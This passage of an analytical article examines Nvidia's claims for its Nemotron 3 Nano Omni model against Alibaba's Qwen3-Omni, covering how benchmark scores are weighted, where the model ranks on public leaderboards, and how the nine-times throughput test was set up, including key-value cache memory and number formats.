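The last row averages the three knowledge subtests (SD-QA, MMSU and OpenBookQA) into one score and the three open-ended subtests into another, then averages those two scores equally with IFEval, BBH and AdvBench. This more than triples Nvidia's lead, so the plain average doesn't always favour Nvidia's model. But there is no single correct weighting, and a lead of 0.6 points is small enough for the choice of weighting to decide which model leads.

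*VoiceBench*'s list of subtests has also changed. The overall score in an earlier version of the leaderboard, in the benchmark's code repository, covered only seven subtests and left out BBH and WildVoice. On those seven, Nvidia's lead would be 0.2 points.

Sampling error could also explain the lead. If each subtest had 500 requests, each answer was marked right or wrong, and the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about 0.6 points, as large as the lead. Nvidia's model ranks first on the leaderboard under VoiceBench's rules, but this doesn't show that it is a better voice assistant than Qwen3-Omni for most purposes.

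A high VoiceBench score can also reflect skills other than recognizing speech. A model that understands every word of the Paris request can still fail it by using a comma. Nvidia's large lead on IFEval may therefore come from its language model, which the company trained further on written instructions. Qwen3-Omni's lead on SD-QA could likewise reflect better factual knowledge rather than better recognition of accents.

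### Speech recognition

Tests of speech recognition measure hearing more directly, because the model only has to write down what someone says. The usual measure is the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

A lower error rate is better. If a speaker says "the meeting starts at nine" and the model writes "the meeting start at nine today", the model's transcript has one wrong word and one added word. The correct transcript has five words, so two errors give an error rate of 40%.

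Nvidia used the eight English test sets of a public leaderboard called Open ASR, with reasoning off:

| Test set | Type of speech | Nvidia's model | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Meetings | 11.09 | 12.52 |
| Earnings22 | Company earnings calls | 11.27 | 12.30 |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts and online videos | 9.66 | 8.49 |
| LibriSpeech (clean) | Audiobooks, easier recordings | 1.57 | 1.52 |
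| LibriSpeech (other) | Audiobooks, harder recordings | 2.96 | 3.22 |
| SPGISpeech | Company earnings calls | 1.98 | 3.69 |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 3.44 | 2.38 |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 5.60 | 8.26 |
| **Average** | | **5.95** | **6.55** |

On average, Nvidia's model makes about 9% fewer errors. This lead is less fragile than the one on VoiceBench. VoxPopuli contributes the most to it, but without VoxPopuli the model would still be ahead by 6.00% to 6.30%. Removing SPGISpeech as well would bring the two models almost level.

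Which model is better depends on the recording. Nvidia's model makes fewer errors on meetings, earnings calls and parliamentary speeches. Qwen3-Omni does better on GigaSpeech and TED talks. It also does better on a separate test of long, continuous recordings of TED talks, with an error rate of 2.4% compared with 3.11% for Nvidia's model.

Alibaba reports error rates for Qwen3-Omni of 1.22% on LibriSpeech's easier recordings and 2.48% on its harder ones, both lower than the rates Nvidia lists. With Alibaba's figures, Qwen3-Omni would beat Nvidia's model on both LibriSpeech tests, but Nvidia's model would still have the lower average error rate, 5.95% to 6.42%. The two companies' results may differ because of scoring details, such as whether "nine" and "9" count as the same word.

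Nvidia's strength in this area is unsurprising, because it took the model's audio encoder from Parakeet, its dedicated speech recognition system, and trained it further on many millions of transcribed recordings. During reinforcement learning, it also rewarded the model for a low word error rate.

### Understanding other sounds

MMAU covers sound more broadly, with about 10,000 audio clips of speech, music and environmental sounds. Its questions test 27 skills. For example, a model might be given a short piece of music and have to identify which instrument enters last.

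The Instruct version of Qwen3-Omni scores 77.5% on this test, and Nvidia's model scores 74.6%. Neither model reasoned before answering. The Thinking version of Qwen3-Omni scores 75.4%, lower than the Instruct version but still higher than Nvidia's model. Nvidia's model gets 76.9% on environmental sounds, 74.2% on music and 72.8% on speech.

If both companies used all of the roughly 10,000 clips, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points, and the 2.9-point gap would be far too large to be due to chance. The gap would also be better established than any of Nvidia's headline leads on video and audio. In its summary of the audio results in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, Nvidia says that the model outperforms Alibaba's on speech recognition and VoiceBench but does not mention the loss on MMAU, though the score is in its table.

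### Qwen3-Omni as a source of training data

Nvidia also used Qwen3-Omni to produce training examples for its model. For long videos, Nvidia cut each video into 20-second clips and had Qwen3-Omni and similar models describe what could be seen and heard in each clip. Other models, such as OpenAI's open text model GPT-OSS-120B, then wrote questions, answers and reasoning from the descriptions. Nvidia used similar methods for shorter videos and for audio alone.

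This material made up a substantial part of the training on video with sound. In the stage that introduced longer videos, examples combining picture and sound made up about half of the 33.5 billion tokens. Across all supervised training, such examples made up only about 4% of the tokens. The audio stage used about 100 billion tokens, but Nvidia does not say what share of them relied on Qwen3-Omni's descriptions.

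This doesn't invalidate the benchmark scores, because describing training videos is different from supplying answers to test questions, and both models answer the same questions. A company choosing between them can compare their scores without considering how either was trained.

Nvidia's model could still outperform Qwen3-Omni. Nvidia also trained it on human transcripts and on data from other models, filtered some of the generated examples and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Alibaba similarly trained Qwen3-Omni on the output of its own larger models.

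Nvidia used Qwen3-Omni to help create its training data, whereas Alibaba developed its model without that help. This weakens any conclusion about which company has the better method, because Nemotron's lead of a point or so over Qwen3-Omni is not evidence that Nvidia would have done better from the same starting point.

Nvidia's model may also have learned some of Qwen3-Omni's mistakes. If Qwen3-Omni described a viola as a violin, GPT-OSS-120B could not have caught the error, because it processes only text. If Nvidia's model and Qwen3-Omni share mistakes, they are more likely to fail on the same questions, which would make Nvidia's small leads slightly more convincing.

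The loss on MMAU would fit this explanation, since a model that learns about sounds from another model's descriptions may remain slightly worse than that model at recognising them. The audio encoder is an equally plausible cause, because Nvidia started with one built to transcribe speech, a task that depends less on distinguishing instruments or background noises.

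## Public leaderboards and the models compared

Nvidia's accuracy tables compare its model with only three others, too few to show whether it tops a leaderboard. The five public leaderboards list many more. Nvidia's model was first outright on two of them, Daily-Omni and VoiceBench. On OCRBench v2, it was second in English and eleventh in Chinese. No record of its rank on WorldSense or MMLongBench-Doc was found, but both boards list models with higher scores than Nvidia reports for its own.

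### How the boards work

The researchers behind each benchmark also maintain its board, but they add models in different ways:

| Board | How a developer enters a model | Who measures the score | Labels open models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | By email | Maintainers help with the evaluation | Yes |
| OCRBench v2 | By sharing a model or online access to it | Maintainers | Yes |
| WorldSense | By email | Maintainers, for the models in their paper | No |
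| Daily-Omni | No stated procedure | Maintainers, for the models in their paper | Yes |
| VoiceBench | By a request on GitHub | Probably Nvidia, for its own entry | Yes |

The OCRBench v2 ranking is the strongest evidence of the five, because Nvidia can't have produced the score itself. Fu and colleagues ask developers for models that the team can run itself. The leaderboard scores for two older models, GPT-4o and InternVL3-14B, match their results on the benchmark's private questions, so the ranking seems to use images that no developer has seen.

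The VoiceBench entry is probably Nvidia's own measurement, because its nine subtest scores, once rounded, match those in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*. A second run would almost certainly have produced small differences, especially on the open-ended answers that GPT-4 grades.

It is harder to tell whether the Daily-Omni score was measured independently. Zhou and colleagues had listed the model on the leaderboard by 28 April 2026, the day Nvidia released it, so they either accepted Nvidia's score or got early access from Nvidia. The listed score, 74.52%, matches the one Nvidia reports with reasoning off.

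Most of the boards change slowly. Fu and colleagues aim to update theirs every quarter, but they released no update between September 2025 and March 2026. Ma and colleagues changed the MMLongBench-Doc board's files only four times in its first five months, up to November 2025. The Daily-Omni board changed more quickly. Zhou and colleagues refreshed it on 11 March 2026, and Nvidia's entry appeared seven weeks later.

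A leaderboard ranks only the models entered on it, so when updates are slow, a model can be first because nobody has entered a stronger one.

### Second in English, eleventh in Chinese

The March 2026 round of OCRBench v2 ranks 22 models in each language. Nvidia's model appears in it despite coming out in late April, so the maintainers either had early access or added it afterwards. It was there by May. These are some of the results, with ranks in brackets:

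| Model | Open? | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDL Frontier | No | 68.1 (1) | 61.2 (6) |
| Nvidia's model | Yes | 65.8 (2) | 59.0 (11) |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | No | 63.4 (3) | 63.8 (3) |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | Yes | 61.3 (6) | 60.0 (8) |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Yes | 59.0 (9) | 59.5 (10) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 58.7 (10) | 64.1 (2) |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Yes | 44.9 (17) | 61.5 (5) |

In English, Nvidia's model ranks first among the open models on the leaderboard. Despite its small size, it also scores higher than large closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

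The board also includes the comparison with Qwen3-Omni that is missing from Nvidia's own table. Nvidia's model leads by 4.5 points in English, but the lead would be 2.3 points without calculation, where it scores 86.9% to Qwen3-Omni's 67.0%. Qwen3-Omni scores higher on locating text, 62.0% to 56.2%.

Some of the English scores may depend more on output format than on reading ability. One of the eight abilities tested is locating and reading text together, which requires a model to give coordinates in the format the test expects. GPT-5.2 scores 2.2% on it and MiniCPM-o 4.5 scores zero. Fu and colleagues found that an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 51.6% on the public questions once they adapted the prompt to its usual format. It scores 1.2% on the leaderboard, which uses the standard prompt. A gain of 50 points on one ability would raise a model's English average by about six points.

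Nvidia's model would still be second if the average left out that ability, but its lead over GLM-4.6V-Flash would shrink from 6.8 points to 1.7.

In Chinese, four open models rank above Nvidia's, including two omni models, Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5. The main weakness of Nvidia's model is understanding, where it scores 76% and Qwen3-Omni scores 92%. All the understanding scores are even numbers, which suggests a test of about 50 questions. The gap would then be only eight questions, but it lowers the average for Nvidia's model by 3.2 points, more than its one-point deficit to Qwen3-Omni.

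### First on Daily-Omni by 11 questions

On release day, the top of the Daily-Omni board looked like this:

| Model | Open? | Score | 30-second clips | 60-second clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's model | Yes | 74.5 | 74.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | Yes | 73.6 | 76.0 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 73.1 | 69.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | Yes | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 67.8 | 67.2 | 68.5 |

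Judging by the percentages, Nvidia's model answered 892 questions correctly and Qwen3-Omni Thinking answered 881. Nvidia's model got eight fewer right on the shorter clips and 19 more right on the longer ones. The board lists reasoning and non-reasoning models together, so this compares Nvidia's model with reasoning off to Qwen's with reasoning on.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores about six points higher than Nvidia's model at identifying which sight and sound occurred together, but 17 points lower at comparing events.

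Qwen3-Omni would rank first with Alibaba's own, higher score. It would also rank first with the 76.2% listed on Wizwand's *Audiovisual Understanding & Reasoning on Daily-Omni*, a web page that collects scores from research papers and dates that result to February 2026.

### First on VoiceBench by half a point

Nvidia's model scores 89.39 on the VoiceBench leaderboard, just ahead of second-placed Ultravox-GLM-4P7 at 88.86. Ultravox is an open model that accepts audio and text but not images. It was in first place on 28 March 2026, a month before Nvidia's release, according to the *VoiceBench* listing on the website Codesota.

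Nvidia's model again leads overall because of IFEval, the instruction-following subtest. It beats Ultravox by 12.4 points there, which adds 1.4 points to the difference in their overall averages. Ultravox averages higher on the other eight subtests, 90.4 to 89.5, and is far better on the factual questions of SD-QA, 84.2% to 71.4%.

Qwen3-Omni isn't on this board at all. Its score of 88.8 would put it almost level with Ultravox.

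### No recorded rank on WorldSense or MMLongBench-Doc

The WorldSense standings from January 2026 predate Nvidia's model. Hong and colleagues listed Gemini 2.5 Pro first and the open model Video-SALMONN 2+ second. With the 55.4% that Nvidia reported, its model would have ranked third.

The 1.1-point gap to second place is about 35 of the 3,172 questions. If the models' errors were independent, the gap's standard error would be about 1.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Video-SALMONN 2+ is more than twice the size of Nvidia's model, and its 7-billion-parameter version scores 50.9%. Nvidia's model would therefore have been the best open model on the board below 72 billion parameters.

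The January board can also mislead because it omits Qwen3-Omni. Alibaba's best model on it was Qwen2.5-Omni, with 45.4%. Adding Nvidia's score would suggest a ten-point lead over Alibaba, but Nvidia's lead over Qwen3-Omni is only 1.4 points.

OpenIXCLab's MMLongBench-Doc leaderboard listed 19 models in August 2026. The leader was a closed omni model, released in November 2025, that has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion per token. It scored 61.9%, compared with 57.5% for Nvidia's model. If the leader was already listed in April 2026, Nvidia's model was never first overall.

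It may still have led the open models. The best open model on the board in July 2025 scored 42.4%, so 57.5% would have been a large advance.

### The models in Nvidia's tables

Nvidia compares Nemotron 3 Nano Omni with three models. Qwen3-Omni is the obvious comparison because it is open and the same size. The comparison with Nemotron Nano V2 VL shows how much Nvidia has improved on its previous model. Qwen3.5-Omni Flash belongs to Alibaba's newer, closed generation.

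Flash beats Nvidia's model on most of the tests for which Nvidia lists both scores. The figures for Nvidia's model below are with reasoning on, except for MMAU:

| Benchmark | Nvidia's model | Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 57.5 | 53.6 | +3.9 |
| VoiceBench | 89.4 | 87.8 | +1.6 |
| MathVista | 82.8 | 82.9 | −0.1 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 88.5 | 89.0 | −0.5 |
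| CharXiv (reasoning questions) | 63.6 | 64.4 | −0.8 |
| RefCOCO (finding described objects) | 90.5 | 92.6 | −2.1 |
| WorldSense | 55.4 | 57.8 | −2.4 |
| OCRBench (first version) | 86.6 | 89.1 | −2.5 |
| Video-MME | 72.2 | 77.0 | −4.8 |
| MMAU | 74.6 | 80.4 | −5.8 |
| MMMU | 70.8 | 76.9 | −6.1 |
| Daily-Omni | 74.1 | 81.8 | −7.7 |

Flash also has lower word error rates in speech recognition, at 1.3% and 2.4% on the two LibriSpeech test sets, compared with 1.57% and 2.96% for Nvidia's model. Nvidia's model does better in only two of these 14 comparisons, but both are on leaderboards that Nvidia says the model leads.

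The 7.7-point deficit on Daily-Omni is too large to be due to chance, at more than four times its standard error even if the two models' errors were independent. The smaller deficit on WorldSense is just under twice its standard error under the same assumption.

Nvidia probably copied Flash's scores from Alibaba. Nvidia's table has no Flash scores for OCRBench v2 or VoiceBench's nine subtests, which it could have filled in by running the tests itself. Different settings could therefore account for part of these score differences too. Wizwand lists a Daily-Omni score of 61.5% for Flash combined with a method labelled MTSS. That is 20 points below the score in Nvidia's table, so the test conditions must have been very different.

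Nvidia deserves some credit for including Flash, which often beats Nvidia's own model. But Flash's scores also contradict the broadest version of Nvidia's leaderboard claim. Flash isn't on the Daily-Omni leaderboard, where its score of 81.8% would have put it first by a wide margin.

### What "topping" can mean

Nvidia did not limit its claim of "topping six leaderboards" to any class of model. For the five accuracy boards, the evidence supports these ranks:

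| Board | Date of standings | Rank among all models | Rank among open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 28 April 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| VoiceBench | Undated | 1 | 1 |
| OCRBench v2, English | May 2026 | 2 | 1 |
| OCRBench v2, Chinese | May 2026 | 11 | 5 |
| WorldSense | January 2026 | 3, if added | 2, if added |
| MMLongBench-Doc | August 2026 | 2 at best | Unknown |

The ranks may have changed since, but no standings from late 2026 have turned up.

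The "topping" claim holds for two leaderboards if it means first among all models, and for three if it means first among open models, counting only English results on OCRBench v2. It holds for WorldSense only if the comparison also excludes much larger models such as Video-SALMONN 2+.

The evidence best fits the claim that Nvidia's model led open omni models of about its own size. The known standings do not contradict this on the English half of OCRBench v2 or on the other four boards. On MMLongBench-Doc, the only support is Nvidia's own comparison with Qwen3-Omni.

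First place among open omni models is useful to someone who needs one downloadable model for pictures, video and sound. It is also much easier to achieve, because it mostly means beating Qwen3-Omni. On the Daily-Omni board, the best open omni model after Nvidia's and the two versions of Qwen3-Omni is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which scores 62.1%.

### Open omni models that Nvidia left out

Nvidia's tables include no models from MiniCPM-o, Ant Group's Ming-Omni, Meituan's LongCat-Omni or Google's Gemma, four other families that include open omni models. Showing that Nemotron 3 Nano Omni leads all open omni models would require scores for these as well.

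MiniCPM-o 4.5 is the only one with results on the OCRBench v2 board, where it trails Nvidia's model by 20.9 points in English and leads by 2.5 in Chinese. The format problem can't be the only cause of the English gap, because even a perfect score for locating and reading text would add just 12.5 points to MiniCPM-o 4.5's average.

Nvidia also left out one of its own omni models. *OmniVinci* (2026) describes this model, which takes images, video and sound. Wizwand lists its Daily-Omni score as 66.5%, eight points below the new model's, so including it would have made the new model look better.

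OmniVinci's results also show how quickly a reported lead can shrink. Nvidia announced that OmniVinci beat Qwen2.5-Omni by 19.05 points on Daily-Omni. OmniVinci scored 66.5%, which implies about 47.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Zhou and colleagues' board now gives the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni 62.1%, which would reduce the lead to 4.4 points. The most likely reason is a change in how the researchers ran the older model.

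It is reasonable to compare a model with only a few rivals. Running each one on dozens of tests takes time, and copying scores from other developers mixes results from different settings. Size also narrows the list, since a company that wants to run a model on a single GPU has little use for a model ten times as large.

But limiting the comparison by size makes more sense for a claim about efficiency than for one about leaderboards, because none of the five accuracy leaderboards ranks models by size class. A model must outscore the large models as well to rank first.

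### Open models that don't take audio

On documents, the stronger competition comes from vision-language models, which take text and images but not sound. LLM Stats, a website that collects developers' published scores, lists several open ones with better results than Nvidia's model. Its page on the benchmark by Ma and colleagues has two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, and LLM Stats' *OCRBench-V2 (en)* has three from the Qwen3-VL family:

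| Model | MMLongBench-Doc | OCRBench v2, English |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's model, reasoning on | 57.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 59.5 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | – | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | – | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B Instruct | 57.0 | 67.1 |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the most relevant of these. Like Nvidia's model, it uses about 3 billion parameters per token, and its total parameter count is only slightly higher than Nvidia's. It leads by two points on MMLongBench-Doc, which is about one standard error if the two models' errors are independent. The models may therefore be equally good at this test, but the scores don't support a claim that Nvidia's is the best open model of its size for long documents.

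The OCRBench v2 scores in this table come from developers' own tests, so they aren't comparable with the scores on the public board. None of the three Qwen3-VL models appears on that board. If Qwen3-VL-32B kept its narrow lead over Nvidia's model on the board's private questions, Nvidia's would no longer be the best open model in English.

Nvidia used these families to make training data. It relabeled unreliable image examples with Qwen3-VL models and took written-out reasoning from models in the Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 families. All three were therefore available before the release, so timing doesn't explain why Nvidia left them out.

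The argument for leaving out specialist models is that they do a different job. Nvidia presents its model as a replacement for separate vision and speech systems, which means dividing its training among more kinds of input. Matching a document specialist while also understanding speech would be an achievement even if the model didn't rank first.

The case for including vision-language models is stronger for claims about document leaderboards, because they compete on both MMLongBench-Doc and OCRBench v2, neither of which contains audio. A company that only needs to search reports would gain nothing from audio support, and would want to know that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B may work equally well.

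### Higher scores from newer models

LLM Stats now lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus at 62.0% on MMLongBench-Doc. That is 4.5 points above Nvidia's model and nearly the same as the top score on the public board in August.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 is the clearest sign that other models have overtaken Nvidia's on Daily-Omni. LLM Stats' *DailyOmni Leaderboard* lists it at 83.5%, about nine points above Nvidia's model and slightly above Qwen3.5-Omni Flash. It has 311 billion parameters, ten times as many as Nvidia's model, so it may need several GPUs. Its score doesn't affect the claim about models the size of Nvidia's, and it counts as an open successor only if Xiaomi released its weights after Nvidia's launch.

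We found no later open omni model of about 30 billion parameters that scores higher than Nvidia's on any of the five leaderboards. This is weak evidence that none exists, because developers often publish results months before anyone adds them to a leaderboard.

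## The speed test behind the nine-times figure

Nvidia's nine-times claim comes from one test, in which each model took in 512 video frames and wrote 8,000 tokens. In a matching test with document pages, Nvidia's model had 7.5 times the output throughput of Qwen3-Omni. When the GPU served a single user, Nvidia's model was less than three times as fast.

### The setup

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* gives these test conditions:

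| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| GPU | One Nvidia B200, a data-centre model |
| Software | vLLM, nightly build of 19 April 2026 |
| Text input | 50 tokens |
| Document input | 32 page images of 1,024 × 1,536 pixels |
| Video input | 512 frames of 512 × 512 pixels |
| Output | 8,000 tokens |
| Format of Nvidia's model | NVFP4 |
| Format of Qwen3-Omni | FP8, dynamic |
| Format of Nemotron Nano V2 VL | NVFP4 |
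| Token dropping | 50% |

A nightly build is a daily snapshot of a program's code, taken between numbered releases. With dynamic FP8, vLLM converts a 16-bit model to 8 bits itself, so nobody has to prepare an 8-bit version in advance.

Nvidia lists no sound in either workload. The test behind a claim about omni models therefore covers only pictures and text.

The 32 pages come to 49,152 tokens. For Nvidia's model, the 512 video frames come to about 75,000 tokens after frame merging and 42,000 after token dropping.

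Nvidia writes that all measurements used token dropping, but doesn't say whether it took effect for Qwen3-Omni. vLLM's general setting for token dropping works only for models whose code supports it. If only Nvidia's model dropped tokens, Qwen3-Omni may have had to process almost twice as many tokens per video.

The document test largely avoids this problem because token dropping applies to video and shouldn't affect separate page images. Nvidia's model still led by 7.5 times on documents, so token dropping can't be the main reason for its advantage. It could explain why the lead was larger on video.

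### The results

Nvidia set the interactivity target at 50 output tokens per second for each user. It published these results:

| Measurement | Nvidia's model | Qwen3-Omni | Nemotron Nano V2 VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream speed (tokens per second) | More than 500 | 175–210 | 250 |
| Time to first token, documents | About 1.3 s | More than 2.5 s | – |
| Lead of Nvidia's model in output throughput, video | – | 9 times | 3 times (workload not stated) |
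| Lead of Nvidia's model in output throughput, documents | – | 7.5 times | – |

Nvidia did not publish the totals behind the ratios in the last two rows, but it reports that its model reached 5,000 tokens per second on documents while handling as many simultaneous requests as it could. If that was the model's peak, it would have served at most 100 users at the target speed. It had 7.5 times the throughput of Qwen3-Omni, which would have served at most about 13.

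At those upper limits, one GPU would finish about 2,250 of the 8,000-token answers per hour with Nvidia's model and 300 with Qwen3-Omni. Each user would wait about 160 seconds for the full answer with either model, plus the time to first token.

### Which result each claim uses

Nvidia's public claims draw on several of these measurements:

| Public claim | Where it appears | Measurement behind it |
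|---|---|---|
| 9 times higher throughput at the same interactivity | Announcement and vLLM post | Video test against Qwen3-Omni |
| "Up to 9x" more efficient agents | Headline of the announcement | Probably the same test |
| 9.2 times on video and 7.4 times on documents | Technical blog post and vLLM post | Probably the same two tests, before rounding |
| 3 times higher single-stream speed than Qwen3-Omni | Introduction to the technical report | 2.4 to 2.9 times, rounded up |
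| About 3 times higher throughput for video | Forum post | Unclear |
| About 2.75 times lower compute for video | Forum post | No published measurement |

The chart in the vLLM post compares Nvidia's model with one "alternative open omni model". The post doesn't name that model, but it was probably Qwen3-Omni.

The small differences between the launch posts and the technical report look like rounding. Rounded to the nearest half, 9.2 becomes 9 and 7.4 becomes 7.5.

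The "~3×" in Nvidia's forum post is more likely a comparison with Nemotron Nano V2 VL than the single-stream lead over Qwen3-Omni, since "throughput" usually means the total for all users.

The basis for the "~2.75×" figure is less clear. Frame merging and token dropping together cut the video input from about 141,000 tokens to 42,000, but that is a reduction by a factor of about 3.4. Nobody can check the claim without a stated baseline.

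### Memory per token of context

The main reason for the large lead under load is probably how much each model has to remember about its input.

Most language models use attention layers, which relate each new token to all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, each attention layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has processed. This key-value cache grows with every page, frame and word the model processes.

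Nvidia's model has few attention layers and relies mainly on Mamba layers. These compress all the tokens so far into a summary that takes up the same amount of memory after 100 tokens as after 100,000.

The size of the cache follows from a model's published configuration:

bytes per token = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the layer stores both keys and values. Heads are parallel parts of an attention layer, and the head size is how many numbers each head stores in a key or a value.

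| | Nvidia's model | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 6 | 48 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 2 | 4 |
| Head size | 128 | 128 |
| Numbers stored per token | 3,072 | 49,152 |
| Memory per token at 8 bits | 3.1 kB | 49 kB |
| Memory per token at 16 bits | 6.1 kB | 98 kB |

The Qwen3-Omni column uses the configuration of Alibaba's 30B-A3B text model. vLLM's documentation for its Qwen3-Omni code, *qwen3_omni_moe_thinker*, shows that the language part of Qwen3-Omni builds on the code for that text model's family.

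Qwen3-Omni therefore stores 16 times as many numbers per token in its cache. Nvidia kept its own model's cache in 8 bits but doesn't state the format it used for Qwen3-Omni. If that was 16 bits, Qwen3-Omni's cache took 32 times as much memory per token.

The Mamba summaries reduce this advantage slightly. Nvidia's model has 23 Mamba layers, and their summaries take up about 48 MB per request at the 32-bit precision Nvidia uses. For inputs of fewer than about 1,000 tokens, Nvidia's model needs more memory than Qwen3-Omni with an 8-bit cache, but for long documents the extra 48 MB hardly matters.

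By the end of a request in the document test, the model has about 57,200 tokens in its context: 49,152 for the pages, 50 for the text and 8,000 for the answer. (This assumes that Qwen3-Omni also uses 1,536 tokens per page.) A B200 has about 180 GB of memory. If 120 GB of that is free for requests once the weights have loaded, the GPU can hold:

| Model | Memory per document request | Requests that fit in 120 GB |
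|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's model | 0.22 GB | About 535 |
| Qwen3-Omni, 8-bit cache | 2.8 GB | 42 |
| Qwen3-Omni, 16-bit cache | 5.6 GB | 21 |

Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, also warns that long inputs need a lot of memory. It estimates that the Thinking version needs at least 69 GB for a 15-second video and 132 GB for a two-minute one. Those figures are for BF16 weights and a different program, so they don't apply directly to Nvidia's test.

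### Why the lead grows with more users

How fast the GPU can read its memory matters more to the result than how much the memory can hold. Capacity alone doesn't explain the result, because Qwen3-Omni probably served about 13 users in the document test, fewer than the 21 to 42 that fit in memory. The estimates below are rough because Nvidia has not published a timing breakdown.

When serving one user, the GPU must read the weights needed for each token, about 3 billion in both models, and the user's whole cache. Halfway through a document answer, the cache is about 0.2 GB for Nvidia's model and 2.6 or 5.2 GB for Qwen3-Omni. A B200 can read about 8,000 GB per second, so reading 5.2 GB takes about 0.65 milliseconds. Qwen3-Omni needs about 5 milliseconds per token in total, so its larger cache is only a small part of why it is slower. The lower-bit weights and different layers of Nvidia's model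 probably account for most of the remaining difference in speed.

As the number of users grows, the GPU can still share the weights it reads among them, but their tokens need different experts, so it soon has to read most of the model. It can't share the caches, because each one belongs to a single request. With 13 users, the GPU has to read 34 or 68 GB of caches at every step for Qwen3-Omni. Nvidia's model needs only about 21 GB of caches for 100 users.

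At 50 tokens per second for each user, a step can take at most 20 milliseconds on average. The GPU can read at most 160 GB in that time, and usually reads much less. Qwen3-Omni's weights take up about 30 GB, and with 13 users the GPU already has to read between 64 and 98 GB per step. It also needs time to process new documents, so adding many more users would push each user's speed below the target.

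Nvidia's model can serve more users until a different limit slows it down, probably the time it takes to process new documents. With 100 users who each wait 160 seconds for an answer, a new document arrives every 1.6 seconds. Processing it takes up to 1.3 seconds, or about 80% of the available time.

At the target, the two models probably have different bottlenecks. Qwen3-Omni spends most of its time reading caches, while Nvidia's model spends most of its time processing new inputs.

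The result for Nemotron Nano V2 VL supports this explanation. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni has three times the throughput of Nemotron Nano V2 VL and 7.5 to 9 times that of Qwen3-Omni. If the workloads were the same, the older Nemotron model had 2.5 to 3 times the throughput of Qwen3-Omni, even though it uses all 12 billion of its parameters for every token and Qwen3-Omni uses only 3 billion. Like the new model, it combines attention with Mamba layers. However, its weights were in NVFP4, so the layers may not account for all of its advantage over Qwen3-Omni.

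### Short answers reduce the lead

The test's 8,000-token answers favour Nvidia's model. For a single user with the 32-page input, total time is the time to first token plus the number of output tokens divided by the single-stream speed:

| | 8,000-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's model | 1.3 + 16.0 = 17.3 s | 1.3 + 0.2 = 1.5 s |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.5 + 38.1 to 45.7 = 40.6 to 48.2 s | 2.5 + 0.5 to 0.6 = 3.0 to 3.1 s |
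| Lead of Nvidia's model | 2.3 to 2.8 times | About 2 times |
| Time saved | 23 to 31 s | About 1.5 s |

When the answer is short, the user spends most of the time waiting for the model to read the pages, so the overall ratio approaches the ratio of the two times to first token, about two.

The lead under load would probably shrink much more. If processing a document occupies the GPU for the whole time to first token, Nvidia's model can start at most 0.77 requests per second and Qwen3-Omni at most 0.4. Generating a 100-token answer adds little work, so Nvidia's model would complete close to two times as many requests as Qwen3-Omni, rather than 7.5 times as many. The exact figure could differ because some preparation, such as resizing images, may run on other hardware at the same time.

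Many real requests have short answers, such as the total on an invoice, the date of a contract, or a few tags for a video. An 8,000-token output implies that reasoning is on, because it is far above Nvidia's recommended cap for answers without reasoning.

Reasoning is often worth the wait on documents, but it barely changes the model's scores on WorldSense and Daily-Omni. Someone asking similar questions about a video would have good reason to turn reasoning off, but the nine-times lead comes from a video test with very long outputs.

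### Tokens per second and answers per second

Both models wrote 8,000 tokens per request in the test, but in normal use each model decides when to stop.

Suppose Nvidia's model generates 8,000 tokens to answer a question about a document and Qwen3-Omni generates 2,000. A 7.5-times lead in tokens per second then shrinks to about 1.9 times in answers per second, ignoring the time spent on inputs. If Nvidia's model generated 7.5 times as many tokens per answer, the lead would disappear.

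Nemotron could also reason more briefly than Qwen3-Omni, which would make its lead in answers per hour even larger than its lead in throughput. Nvidia did not publish how many tokens either model uses on the benchmarks, so its throughput figures can't be converted into answers per hour.

The two models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph may be more tokens for one than for the other. For English, the difference is usually small compared with a factor of 7.5.

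### Different number formats

Nvidia ran its own model with mostly 4-bit weights and Qwen3-Omni with 8-bit weights (FP8). This is reasonable if the aim is to compare what a customer can deploy. Nvidia offers an official NVFP4 version of its model, while Qwen's vLLM instructions use BF16, which is slower than the FP8 that Nvidia used for Qwen3-Omni.

But the difference in speed then reflects the format as well as the model. Nvidia also offers its model in FP8, so it could have run both models in the same format and published that result too.

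Qwen3-Omni also has a 4-bit version, which takes up about 17 GB, compared with about 60 GB in BF16, according to *Qwen3-Omni*, a guide to running the model on AMD's GPUs. This version may not have been available in April 2026, and it uses a different 4-bit format from NVFP4, so it might not run as fast on a B200.

Smaller weights would probably help Qwen3-Omni only modestly, because they don't shrink its cache. Going from 8 to 4 bits would save at most about 15 GB of reading per step, enough for three to six document users beyond the estimated 13. That would reduce Nemotron's lead from 7.5 times to between five and six.

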